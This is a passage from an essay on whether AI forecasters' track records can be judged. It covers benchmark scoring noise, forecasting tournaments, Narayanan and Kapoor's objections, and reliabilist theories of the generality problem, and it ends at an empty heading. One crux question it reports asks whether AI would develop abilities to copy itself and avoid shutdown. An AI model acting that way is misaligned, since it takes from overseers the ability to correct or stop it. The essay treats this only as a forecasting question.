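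Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the long tasks in the collection. Forecasts of 10 hours and 60 hours would both be compatible with that result, so it could not show which forecaster understood AI better.

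The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability on the same kind of task, the predicted length falls to hours or days of human work.

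Sometimes the same system gets different scores on the same test. OpenAI reported about 24% for o3 on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured nearer 19%. Someone who had forecast 19% was either about right or off by five points, depending on whose figure counts, and question writers may not specify that. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. AI Digest rejected o3's reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it came from the best of five attempts. A test can also change after forecasters have made their predictions. The operators of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that respondents were forecasting.

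One can respond by narrowing the type, for example to forecasts made since 2025 about tests with a fixed set-up. This makes the questions more alike but leaves each forecaster with only a few, and the errors on those questions are correlated.

### Best available evidence, or skill with curves?

One reason to rely on benchmarks is that there is little else to judge forecasters by. In the 2025 survey, hundreds of people answered five benchmark questions with checkable answers, but only one question about money. Benchmarks can also test a premise of a forecaster's broader view. If someone argues that AI will change little because language models are about to stop improving, and the models then improve on every test, the argument loses its main support, however much that person knows about the economy.

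Success gives less support, because people with the same benchmark forecasts can draw very different conclusions from them. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how informative they think benchmarks are about progress towards such AI, and no benchmark result can settle that. The survey also supports this point. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 on the benchmarks, and those who expected it later had 0.059, a gap easily within the range of chance (p = 0.39). Both groups were about right on benchmarks, so their success does not show that the world is on track for the respondents' median date of 2030, a conclusion that AI Futures Project says one might naively draw.

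Skeptics can add that benchmark questions are a biased sample of questions about AI. Cotra declined to mechanically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes, even though AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. One reason was that she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI systems. RE-Bench has the same limitation because its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge codebases and many jobs at once. Some other claims about AI can't be scored yet. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that one can grade a SWE-bench forecast, but not the claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended.

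An older model of Cotra's estimated when transformative AI would arrive. She came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, which a retrospective on the model calls an impressive achievement. But she put improvement in algorithms at about 30% a year when it was nearer 200%, an error large enough to spoil the final estimate. Someone who had checked her only on spending and computing per dollar would have trusted her conclusion too much. Forecasts about AI's wider effects usually combine several inputs in the same way, with benchmark scores as one and the behavior of customers, companies or governments as others.

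Success on benchmarks seems to take more than skill at extending curves, because forecasters also need to know when a trend will hold. Respondents who extended the revenue curve, for example, went badly wrong. The survey can't show whether the same people have this skill on both subjects, because it asked only one question about revenue. More than 300 people answered it, which would be plenty for a correlation, so ten more questions about revenue, hiring and adoption would help much more than further respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to make a related comparison when its tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, by checking whether the people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight.

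## Is the long-run future of AI a domain in which anyone could be shown reliable?

Readers who check a forecaster's record on benchmarks or revenue often care more about long-run questions, such as when machines will be able to do most human work or whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Those questions haven't resolved, so nobody has a success rate on them. A success rate for the question type "the long-run future of AI" would be appealing because the type includes the reader's own question, so no skill would have to carry over from another subject.

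A judge could make up for the lack of scored long-run forecasts by counting short-run ones as the same type, since next year's benchmark scores are also part of AI's future. All the scored forecasts would then be short-run, though the long-run ones matter most to the reader. Someone could be called "reliable about the future of AI" without having been tested on any forecast more than a few years ahead.

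The type also covers several subjects. Whether AI causes human extinction by 2100 depends on what engineers can build, how much companies spend, what governments allow, and whether researchers learn to control the systems.

### Failing a test before the date arrives

Some long-run forecasts can look unreliable decades before they resolve. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked a random half how many years it would be before machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked the other half for the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it at 34. These estimates are 17 years apart, so at least one must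 be off by more than eight years.

The combined forecast also moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This is weaker evidence of unreliability, because ChatGPT came out in between and the researchers may have been responding sensibly to news.

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". They may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. It doesn't follow that anyone else does better. Testing whether answers change with the wording of a question can show that a forecaster is unreliable, but it can't show that one is reliable, because even a superforecaster whose answers never changed could be consistently wrong.

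### Short-run accuracy and estimates for 2100

If the people with the best short-run records shared a view about the long run, a reader might reasonably lean towards it. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for this pattern in its persuasion tournament by comparing participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

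Given this result, neither people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe nor people who think it unlikely can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. Giving extra weight to the participants with the best short-run scores would probably produce much the same estimates for 2100 as weighting everyone equally.

The result also doesn't measure anyone's accuracy about 2100, because it compares forecasters' accuracy on other questions with their opinions about 2100. Suppose the accurate forecasters all put some risk between 2% and 4%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 0.1% and the other half say 6%. Both groups average about 3%, so the correlation is roughly zero. If the true risk is 3%, the accurate forecasters are much closer to it, and their skill has carried over. If the true risk is 6%, half of the inaccurate forecasters are exactly right, and the accurate forecasters'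 estimates are all too low.

The test was also weak. According to *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), a mathematical analysis of such contests, even 100 questions are too few to reveal differences in accuracy that would appear over a much longer series. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and one forecaster is always off by 10 percentage points and another by 20, in random directions. The worse forecaster gets the better Brier score about one time in eleven over 100 unrelated questions, and about one time in five over 38, the number that had resolved in the tournament.

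Noise of this kind pushes correlations towards zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that people's scores correlate at 0.4 with their underlying skill, and their skill correlates at 0.3 with their estimates of risk. The expected correlation between scores and estimates is then only 0.12. With 169 participants, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute could easily have missed a real connection.

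The result might also change with the type of question scored. The institute's accuracy scores apparently combined all the subjects, including hydrogen and nuclear weapons. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on the four AI questions, and AI experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction from AI. So a score based on those four questions alone might well correlate with higher estimates of AI risk.

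If forecasters who did well on benchmark questions also gave higher risks of catastrophe, that would be hard to interpret. Someone who expects fast progress will do well on those questions when progress is fast, and may give a higher risk for the same reason. But her estimate of the risk also depends on whether she thinks very capable systems would be dangerous and whether she thinks anyone could stop them, and results on the MATH benchmark don't test either belief.

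### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who deny that AI extinction has a reference class, also deny that anyone's track record could support a probability for it. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways a forecaster could persuade a skeptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgment backed by a track record.

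Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor find no equivalent for AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

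On track records, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who is very good at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't start expecting aliens, because nothing suggests that skill at predicting elections extends to predicting alien landings. This argument is about the type of question, though they also call that a "reference class".

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scores hardly penalize forecasters who exaggerate small risks. In their example, forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts before F had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

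Their figure assumes that F and G answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from which events happen to occur. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is above 1%, and the number needed falls to about 100,000. If every question is about an event with a true probability $p$ below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. On such a question, G's expected score is worse than F's by

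$$(0.01-p)^2$$

which averages about 0.00003. Luck changes the difference by about 0.0006 per question, but over 1,000 questions luck mostly cancels out and the small disadvantage adds up. A record can therefore expose someone who exaggerates small risks, if it includes enough unlikely events. The harder task is finding a thousand unrelated ones that resemble extinction from AI, which brings back the problem with the aliens.

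Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much either. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If humanity survives the century, its survival will favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 to one. Forecasts also varied widely within the groups. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

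Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they had to rely on one of the two groups, they would choose the superforecasters, because earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform domain experts. That research was about other kinds of question, so relying on it here fits poorly with their own example of the aliens. The tournament's later results also weaken their argument, since the two groups did equally well overall and the experts did better on AI.

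One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that the uncertainty also undermines their own claims. If nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or that it would make matters worse, and they claim both. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a good principle for governments, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

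Despite their skepticism, they accept that skill at predicting AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, is evidence of how well someone will predict further milestones. A forecaster might therefore build a long-run forecast from several parts and have a track record on some of them.

### Does a composite question have its own experts?

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, describes trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another, where they lack the evidence or the skills. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

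Trespassing is harder to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Examples include what killed the dinosaurs, which is a question for geologists and climatologists as well as palaeontologists, and whether AI will cause human extinction. A machine-learning researcher trespasses when she predicts how governments will react to a dangerous system, as does a political scientist who predicts how hard the system will be to control.

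Trespassers may answer that their skills carry over. Ballantyne is doubtful, because psychologists have found that skills often fail to transfer between dissimilar subjects, and because trespassers usually have no record in the new field to show that theirs did. We can test a classical pianist's claim to play jazz by asking to hear some, but we can't yet check anyone's forecasts of 2100.

He also cites more encouraging evidence. In one study, historians and high-school students read conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but the other historians still did better than the students. When superforecasters forecast AI, they may be like those other historians, with useful habits but less background knowledge. If nobody is in the position of the specialists in American history, superforecasters could still be the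 best people to ask.

Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, which is awkward for Ballantyne. Superforecasters are trespassing if the field is AI, but AI researchers are trespassing if the field is forecasting. This is the generality problem again, and Ballantyne's definition of a field doesn't settle it. He says that a set of questions makes a field, and that the set can be very narrow. So "the long-run future of AI" could also be a field, and its experts, if it has any, would not be trespassing when they made forecasts about it.

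Whether the long-run future of AI has any experts depends on what an expert is. Ballantyne requires enough evidence and skill to answer a field's questions "reliably or responsibly", so responsible answers are enough. He counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of Newton's views were mistaken, and he allows that even flawless work can miss the truth when the evidence is misleading. By this standard, someone who has mastered the relevant engineering, economics and politics could be an expert on AI's future without being reliable about it. Goldman would not count her as an expert unless she also had enough true beliefs about it.

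Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Even if they all reason responsibly, they can't all be reliable when their conclusions conflict this often.

The long run of AI is so difficult to judge because questions about it are slow to resolve, not because it mixes fields. Superforecasters built their reputations on questions that also mix fields, such as whether a country will leave the euro, which involves economics, law and party politics. They could do so because hundreds of these questions resolved within months.

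Ballantyne suggests that experts either answer narrower questions within their own fields or work with people from other fields. Splitting up the question lets a specialist handle each part, but the errors can multiply. If four specialists each estimate the probability of one step towards extinction, and each estimate is 50% too high, the final figure is about five times too high (1.5⁴). The steps also depend on one another, so a political scientist can't say how governments would respond to a dangerous system without knowing what it would do and how much warning the governments would have.

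### Linking 2030 to 2100

Another approach is to look for nearer events that bear on the distant question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics took part for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants, who were all domain experts.

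The skeptics put in a median of 80 hours of work and the concerned participants 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but their forecasts barely converged. The skeptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, not to anything the skeptics had said.

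The groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the implied chance of catastrophe once it exists is about 0.13% (0.12/90) for the skeptics and 23% (20/88) for the concerned group, though dividing medians gives only a rough figure. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what powerful AI would lead to, and a record of predicting when AI reaches milestones is little evidence of how well someone can predict that.

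The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. But the two groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. Someone who is skeptical about AI risk over the period to 2100 may be fairly worried about the risk over the period to 2500, so whether a forecaster seems concerned or skeptical depends partly on the date in the question.

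Participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI capabilities were weak cruxes.

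In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and asked which events would substantially change their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their probability of extinction if it did or didn't happen.

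These estimates are used to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind. A question has a low value if it is about an event that would change her mind completely but almost certainly won't happen. The question with the highest value was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It had 6.3% of the value of knowing for certain whether extinction would follow.

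McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The most informative platform question, about whether researchers would succeed in aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%, and one about machines matching humans on exams scored 0.14%.

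The exact figures are not very reliable, because they come from only eight raters, who were relatively skeptical about AI risk and made many of these judgments very quickly. But they suggest that the questions popular with forecasters, where forecasters are most likely to build up a record, may have little bearing on the risk of extinction.

### Why a good crux may be a poor test of forecasters

The answer to a forecasting question can change what people believe about 2100 without showing whose beliefs were reliable. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%.

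Suppose the event is a serious but contained AI accident before 2030, and she thinks it would frighten governments into acting. An invented second forecaster also starts at 25% and gives the accident a 20% chance, but thinks it would show that the systems were already out of control.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100, today | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of the accident | 20% | 20% |
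| Risk if the accident happens | 6.2% | 60% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 29.7% | 16.25% |

If the accident happens, both forecasters get a Brier score of 0.64 for it, but one becomes much less worried and the other much more worried. Their scores can't show which of them drew the right conclusion, because the scores measure only the accuracy of the probability they gave the accident, and the forecasters disagree about what would follow from it.

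The reverse can happen too. If one forecaster gives 90% to a benchmark result and another gives 10%, they will get very different scores as forecasters of benchmarks. But if neither thinks the benchmark matters for extinction, the result won't change their extinction estimates for 2100.

Value of information also depends on the forecasters' views about what leads to what. If those views are mistaken, the question with the highest value may be irrelevant to what happens in 2100. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups in the adversarial collaboration was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. A forecaster who predicted that correctly would have shown that she understood her peers, but not necessarily that she understood AI.

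McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. This would catch people who name a crux and then ignore the answer. But someone with a mistaken view can still revise as promised, and both forecasters in the table would pass.

The 2030 results may be more useful as a test of how each side reasons. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Both habits affect forecasts for 2030 as well as for 2100. If AI has transformed the economy by 2030, the skeptics' assumption will have failed on a question both sides could check, and a reader would have some reason to discount their estimates for 2100. How much to discount them would depend on how much they rest on the same assumption,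 since a skeptic may also think that even a very advanced AI would struggle to kill every human.

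## Do the philosophers' solutions pick out one type for an AI forecast?

Philosophers have proposed several rules for finding the relevant type, mostly with simple beliefs in mind, such as Smith's belief about the maple. We can apply these rules to a forecast using an invented example, in which Tom and Beth both forecast whether any AI system will score at least 75% on a certain coding benchmark by the end of next year. The best score was 20% two years ago and 40% last year, and it is now 60%.

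Tom extends the line to 80% and gives the event an 80% probability. Beth finds 20 older benchmarks on which the best score had reached about 60%. On eight of them, the best score rose by at least another 15 points within a year, so she gives the event 40%. To decide whom to trust, a reader has to choose which other forecasts to compare with Tom's and which with Beth's.

### Alston's mental habits

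Alston (1995) argues in *How to Think about Reliability* that the problem disappears once we ask how the mind actually produced the belief. He describes belief formation as a mental habit that works like a mathematical function, taking certain features of a situation as inputs and producing a belief as the output. Smith could have recognized the maple by its leaves, its bark or its overall shape, but she used some of these and ignored the rest. The function she used defines the relevant type. It doesn't matter that it was a Wednesday, because the day was not one of the function's inputs.

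Tom's function turns a series of scores into a probability by extending a line, so his relevant type is "extending a line". Beth's uses the share of similar cases in which something happened as the probability, so her relevant type is "using the frequency among similar cases". If they pooled their work and both said 60%, the type would be "averaging a trend and a base rate", which would have its own success rate.

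Whether AI is part of Tom's type depends on whether his habit varies with the subject. Goldman suggested in 1979 that the relevant processes might be neutral about content, which would exclude AI from the type. Alston thinks people's habits of generalizing usually do vary with the subject. Someone who has met a hundred affectionate golden retrievers may conclude that most are affectionate, but someone who has seen a hundred red books shouldn't conclude that most books are red. Tom may likewise extend trend lines for benchmark scores but not for share prices.

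Alston suggests varying the inputs to find out which function a person uses. We could show Tom the same three numbers labelled first as benchmark scores, then as wheat yields, then as hydrogen prices. If his answers change with the label, the subject is part of his function. If they don't, his forecasts about AI and about wheat belong to the same type.

The second result would be awkward, because lines may predict benchmark scores well and wheat yields badly, and a single success rate for Tom's habit would obscure that difference, which matters to the reader. Alston discusses similar cases in perception, where a person may recognize some kinds of dog more reliably than others. He replies that she probably has many dog-recognizing habits instead of one, because dogs look so different. This reply doesn't help with Tom, since the numbers he responds to are the same whatever their label.

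Alston's definition of reliability also leaves the domain open. A habit is reliable if it would produce mostly true beliefs in a large and varied run of "situations of the sorts we typically encounter". A thermometer can therefore be reliable even though it would fail on the sun. Alston admits that this definition is imprecise and thinks it has the right degree of "sloppiness". That seems fair for thermometers and trees. But the situations Tom typically encounters may be benchmark questions, or a tournament's mixture of questions about AI, wheat and elections, and he could be reliable on one set and unreliable on the other.

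Conee and Feldman objected that a process belongs to natural kinds from several sciences. Recognizing a face, for example, is an electrochemical, an organic and a visual process. When Alston narrowed the choice to the most specific psychologically realistic kind, they replied that reliabilists are supposed to use much broader types. Alston argued that only one function was at work, whatever else was true of the process. He conceded that if there is no fact about which function it was, reliabilists "may as well pack their bags and go home".

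That fact may be hard to find for a forecast, because of Weatherson's question about which stretch of thinking counts. Alston suggests that only the final step of a long deliberation may count, and leaves the matter to psychologists. Beth's final step, from "eight out of 20" to 40%, looks fine even if she chose the 20 benchmarks badly. Alston can still fault her forecast, because he follows Goldman in judging an inference and its inputs separately. The reader would then need another type for the way Beth chose her benchmarks.

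### Beebe's dividing factors

In 2004, James Beebe proposed a two-step rule that uses statistics to decide how broad the type should be. Dutant and Olsson explain and criticize it in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013).

The first requires that all members of the type solve the same problem, use the same procedure and share the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same basic mental capacities. Tom and Beth solve the same problem by different procedures, so they start in different classes. But this requirement still leaves infinitely many types. "Extending a line on a Wednesday" passes, for example, because all the Wednesday forecasts in Tom's class share the same problem, procedure and architecture.

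The second step is to divide the class wherever a factor makes a difference to the truth. A factor $C$ divides a type $T$ if

$$P(\text{true belief}\mid T\text{ and }C)\neq P(\text{true belief}\mid T)$$

A class is homogeneous if no factor divides it, and the relevant type is the broadest homogeneous class that contains the process. In Beebe's example, good light and a short distance both make visual beliefs more likely to be true, so they are part of the type. The day of the week presumably makes no difference, so the type doesn't include it.

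Beebe's rule is about true beliefs, so we'll count a forecast as right if it gave what happened a probability above 50%. The table contains invented results for everyone who uses Tom's procedure and everyone who uses Beth's. We'll treat the shares as exact long-run probabilities.

| Forecasts | Extending a line: right/made | Share right | Using base rates: right/made | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
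| All | 140/200 | 70% | 120/200 | 60% |
| Not about AI | 60/100 | 60% | 60/100 | 60% |
| About AI | 80/100 | 80% | 60/100 | 60% |
| AI benchmarks | 54/60 | 90% | 36/60 | 60% |
| AI revenue | 26/40 | 65% | 24/40 | 60% |
| AI benchmarks, on a Wednesday | 9/10 | 90% | 6/10 | 60% |

In Tom's class, "is about AI" is a dividing factor because it raises the share from 70% to 80%. "Is about a benchmark" then raises it to 90%. The day of the week doesn't change the share. If there are no other dividing factors, Tom's relevant type is "extending a line on an AI benchmark".

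None of these factors divides Beth's class, so her relevant type is "using base rates" on any subject. Under the rule, we therefore judge Tom by forecasts about AI benchmarks and Beth by forecasts about everything, although they answered the same question. This is less unfair than it sounds, because Beth's 60% would be the same if we counted only forecasts about benchmarks.

Unlike Alston's rule, Beebe's can select a domain even if the forecaster pays no attention to it. But it is extremely sensitive to small differences in reliability. If base-rate forecasts were right 61% of the time about AI and 60% of the time otherwise, "is about AI" would divide Beth's class as well. Dutant and Olsson make the same point about Beebe's assumption that being a middle-aged man doesn't affect the reliability of vision. If being a middle-aged man had even the slightest effect, it would have to be part of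 the type.

### Why the dividing doesn't stop

Dutant and Olsson's main objection is that Beebe's rule, if it selects a type at all, makes every true belief reliable and every false belief unreliable. Of the 60 benchmark forecasts in Tom's class, 54 were right and six were wrong. "Was right" is a factor, and dividing the class by it raises the share of right forecasts from 90% to 100%. The class is therefore not homogeneous, and we have to divide it again. The same is true of any class with both right and wrong forecasts, so we can stop dividing only when the share is 100% or 0%.

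If an AI system reaches 75% on the benchmark, Tom belongs to a type with perfect reliability, and so does somebody who said yes because of a dream. This is the single-case problem again, even though the types can have many members.

One possible repair is to count only factors that affect the verdict. Suppose we call a process reliable if it is right at least 80% of the time, and divide a class only when part of it would then fall on the other side of that threshold. Forecasts in Tom's benchmark class are right 90% of the time, but the six wrong ones form a subclass that is right 0% of the time, so we would still have to divide the class.

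Another repair is to ignore small effects, such as those under ten percentage points. But if we divide a mixed class into right and wrong forecasts, at least one part differs from the whole by 50 points or more. To rule out this division, the cut-off would have to be above 50 points, and we would then ignore every difference in the table.

A better repair comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability inspired Beebe's rule. Salmon allowed only factors that we can identify without referring to the outcome. If we are asking about the color of balls drawn from an urn, for example, we can use the factor "drawn with the left hand" but not "is a red ball". Beebe left out this restriction. Restoring it excludes "was right" and stops the collapse.

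Dutant and Olsson still reject the repaired rule, because some of the factors it allows have nothing to do with good thinking. They imagine that Smith calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. This is a bad method, but it works well near maples. The rule allows "near a maple" as a factor because it describes her surroundings without mentioning whether she is right, so the rule may put her belief in a reliable type.

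The same thing can easily happen with AI forecasts. Suppose that when Tom and Beth make their forecasts, a company already has an unannounced model that scores 85% on the benchmark. In such circumstances, an enthusiast who says yes to every question about AI will nearly always be right, so he counts as reliable under the rule. Careful people who use base rates will often be wrong and so count as unreliable. The rule then measures how likely a forecast was to come true in the circumstances, which can be high even if the forecaster reasoned badly. A reader would want to know that probability, but if she knew about the unannounced model, she wouldn't need Tom's or Beth's forecast.

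The last repair that Dutant and Olsson consider allows only natural kinds, the kinds that appear in scientific laws. This probably rules out "near a maple" and "while a company has a secret model", but "is about AI" is also unlikely to appear in a law of psychology. If we exclude it, Tom's type goes back to "extending a line", which has a success rate of 70%, and the reader no longer learns that his method works better on benchmarks.

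Beebe's first step might bring AI back into the type, because it requires all members of a type to solve the same problem. Dutant and Olsson object that Smith could be solving several problems at once, such as identifying this particular tree or finding out whether there are maples nearby. Similarly, Tom's problem could be continuing a series of numbers or forecasting an AI benchmark. Anyone who chooses the second description puts AI into the type before looking at any statistics.

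They also object that there may be more than one broadest homogeneous class. Suppose that forecasts made by extending a line are always right if they are about AI or look less than a year ahead, and always wrong otherwise. A short-range forecast about AI then belongs to the homogeneous class "about AI" and to the homogeneous class "short-range", and neither contains the other. (This assumes that "about AI or short-range" is not a type in its own right.)

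This objection seems less serious than the others. Both classes contain the narrower class of short-range AI forecasts. Since each is homogeneous, its success rate must equal that of the narrower class, so the reader gets the same number from either one. Dutant and Olsson themselves note that a solution could logically consist of several types, as long as all are reliable or all are unreliable.

### Comesaña's pairs

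Juan Comesaña's 2006 solution defines the relevant type by the content of a belief and the evidence on which the person bases it. Most theories of justification already need to refer to that evidence. Tom's type is "believing that an AI system will reach 75% on this benchmark next year, on the basis of scores of 20%, 40% and 60%". Beth's is "believing that no system will, on the basis of eight cases out of 20".

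This rule selects a method and a domain consisting of a single question. Nobody can have a track record on such a narrow type, so its success rate has to be the share of realistic possible situations in which someone with this evidence would be right. To estimate that share, a reader would have to know roughly how AI develops, which is what she hoped to learn from Tom and Beth.

The rule also gives odd results when a belief could hardly have been false. Suppose someone's horoscope convinces him that an AI system will still be able to score at least 10% on the benchmark next year. The best score is already 60%, so this would be true in practically any realistic situation, whatever the horoscope said. Under the rule, his belief counts as reliably formed, although horoscopes are useless.

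An extension of Comesaña's idea requires reliability with the exact pair and with several broader pairs that resemble it. The horoscope reader does well on his exact belief but not on the broader pair "beliefs about benchmark scores, on the basis of horoscopes", so he rightly fails the stricter requirement.

For Tom, the broader pairs might be forecasts about AI benchmarks from earlier scores, about AI from earlier figures, and about anything from earlier figures. In the table, he is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on these. If reliability requires 75%, only the first two qualify. Whether his forecast is reliable then depends on how broad the pairs have to become, which the extension leaves unspecified. Its defenders can reply that philosophers use many concepts that depend on similarity without measuring it exactly. This is a good answer to the charge that the theory has no content, but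 it doesn't help a reader decide whether a record on all subjects should count against Tom.

Mark Wunderlich proposed in 2003 to use all of a process's types instead of searching for a single one. As Dutant and Olsson describe it, his theory gives each process a vector of reliabilities, one for each type it belongs to. This would be enough to compare Tom with Beth, because in every row of the table, people who extend lines do at least as well as people who use base rates. But of the earlier forecasters, A was better on technology as a whole and B was better on AI, so the reader would have to weight the entries to compare them, and choosing the weights is much like choosing a type.

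### The categories people naturally use

Conee and Feldman argued that ordinary language offers too many types, because the same person may be both "reading" and "reading a newspaper". Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, answers that people tend to settle on the same type. He relies on psychological research on categories, especially Eleanor Rosch's.

Most people shown a kitchen chair call it a chair, not furniture or a kitchen chair. They also recognize things faster at this middle level, and children learn its names earlier. The usual explanation is that people want categories that are few but informative. We can infer almost nothing about an object from the word "furniture", but "chair" lets us infer that it has a seat and that people can sit on it. In Rosch's study, "kitchen chair" added no further features.

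Olsson expects the same of ways of forming beliefs. People will say that Smith is "seeing" a tree and agree that seeing is reliable. He reports that experiments by his colleague Martin Jönsson support this. Participants largely agreed, sometimes unanimously, on how to classify everyday cases, and the processes they considered reliable were mostly those that produced beliefs they considered justified.

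By this approach, Tom's type might be "extrapolating" and Beth's "going by past cases". This is a guess, since Jönsson used everyday scenes, and people may not have settled categories for forecasting AI. Research on events also suggests that people prefer to describe them at a medium time scale, as "walking to school" rather than "crossing the street" or "getting an education". They would probably describe Beth as answering a question about a benchmark, rather than typing a number or spending ten years learning about AI.

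In private correspondence, Goldman raised a harder objection to Olsson, in which narrower categories keep reversing the verdict on reliability. Seeing is reliable, seeing something partly hidden is unreliable, and seeing a person whose face is in plain view is reliable even if the rest of her is hidden. Under Olsson's revised rule, we check whether the narrowest category that has come up is reliable, then select the broadest category with the same verdict. If Susan is partly hidden but her face is visible, the type is "seeing", and if her face is hidden too, the type is "seeing something partly hidden".

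Suppose people discussing Tom use four categories:

- predicting, which they consider unreliable;
- extending a trend, which they consider reliable;
- extending a trend in AI, which they consider unreliable because the field changes so fast;
- extending a trend on an AI benchmark, which they consider reliable.

The narrowest category is reliable, so the rule selects "extending a trend", the broadest reliable category. Tom's type therefore no longer mentions AI, even though the verdict came from a category about AI benchmarks. If someone points out that this benchmark contains mislabelled problems, and everyone agrees that trends on faulty benchmarks are unreliable, the type becomes "predicting" and the verdict changes to unreliable. Olsson expects people to run out of new categories fairly soon. That is plausible for a conversation about whether Susan is over there, but people who argue about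 AI forecasts have a strong interest in finding another category.

The rule also assumes that the categories form a single chain from broad to narrow, but "extending a trend" and "predicting AI" each include forecasts that the other leaves out. If people consider trend extension reliable and AI prediction unreliable, they have to agree on whether Tom's method or his domain takes priority.

Olsson acknowledges that his account describes how people classify and doesn't tell them which classification is correct. This is enough for his purpose, which is to show that the reliabilist's concept of justification is close to the ordinary one. He adds that rival theories don't supply a method for deciding particular cases either. But readers need help with AI forecasters because people disagree about how to classify them. Even agreement wouldn't settle much, since a whole community may wrongly believe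 that trends in AI always continue.

### Lyons's algorithms and parameters
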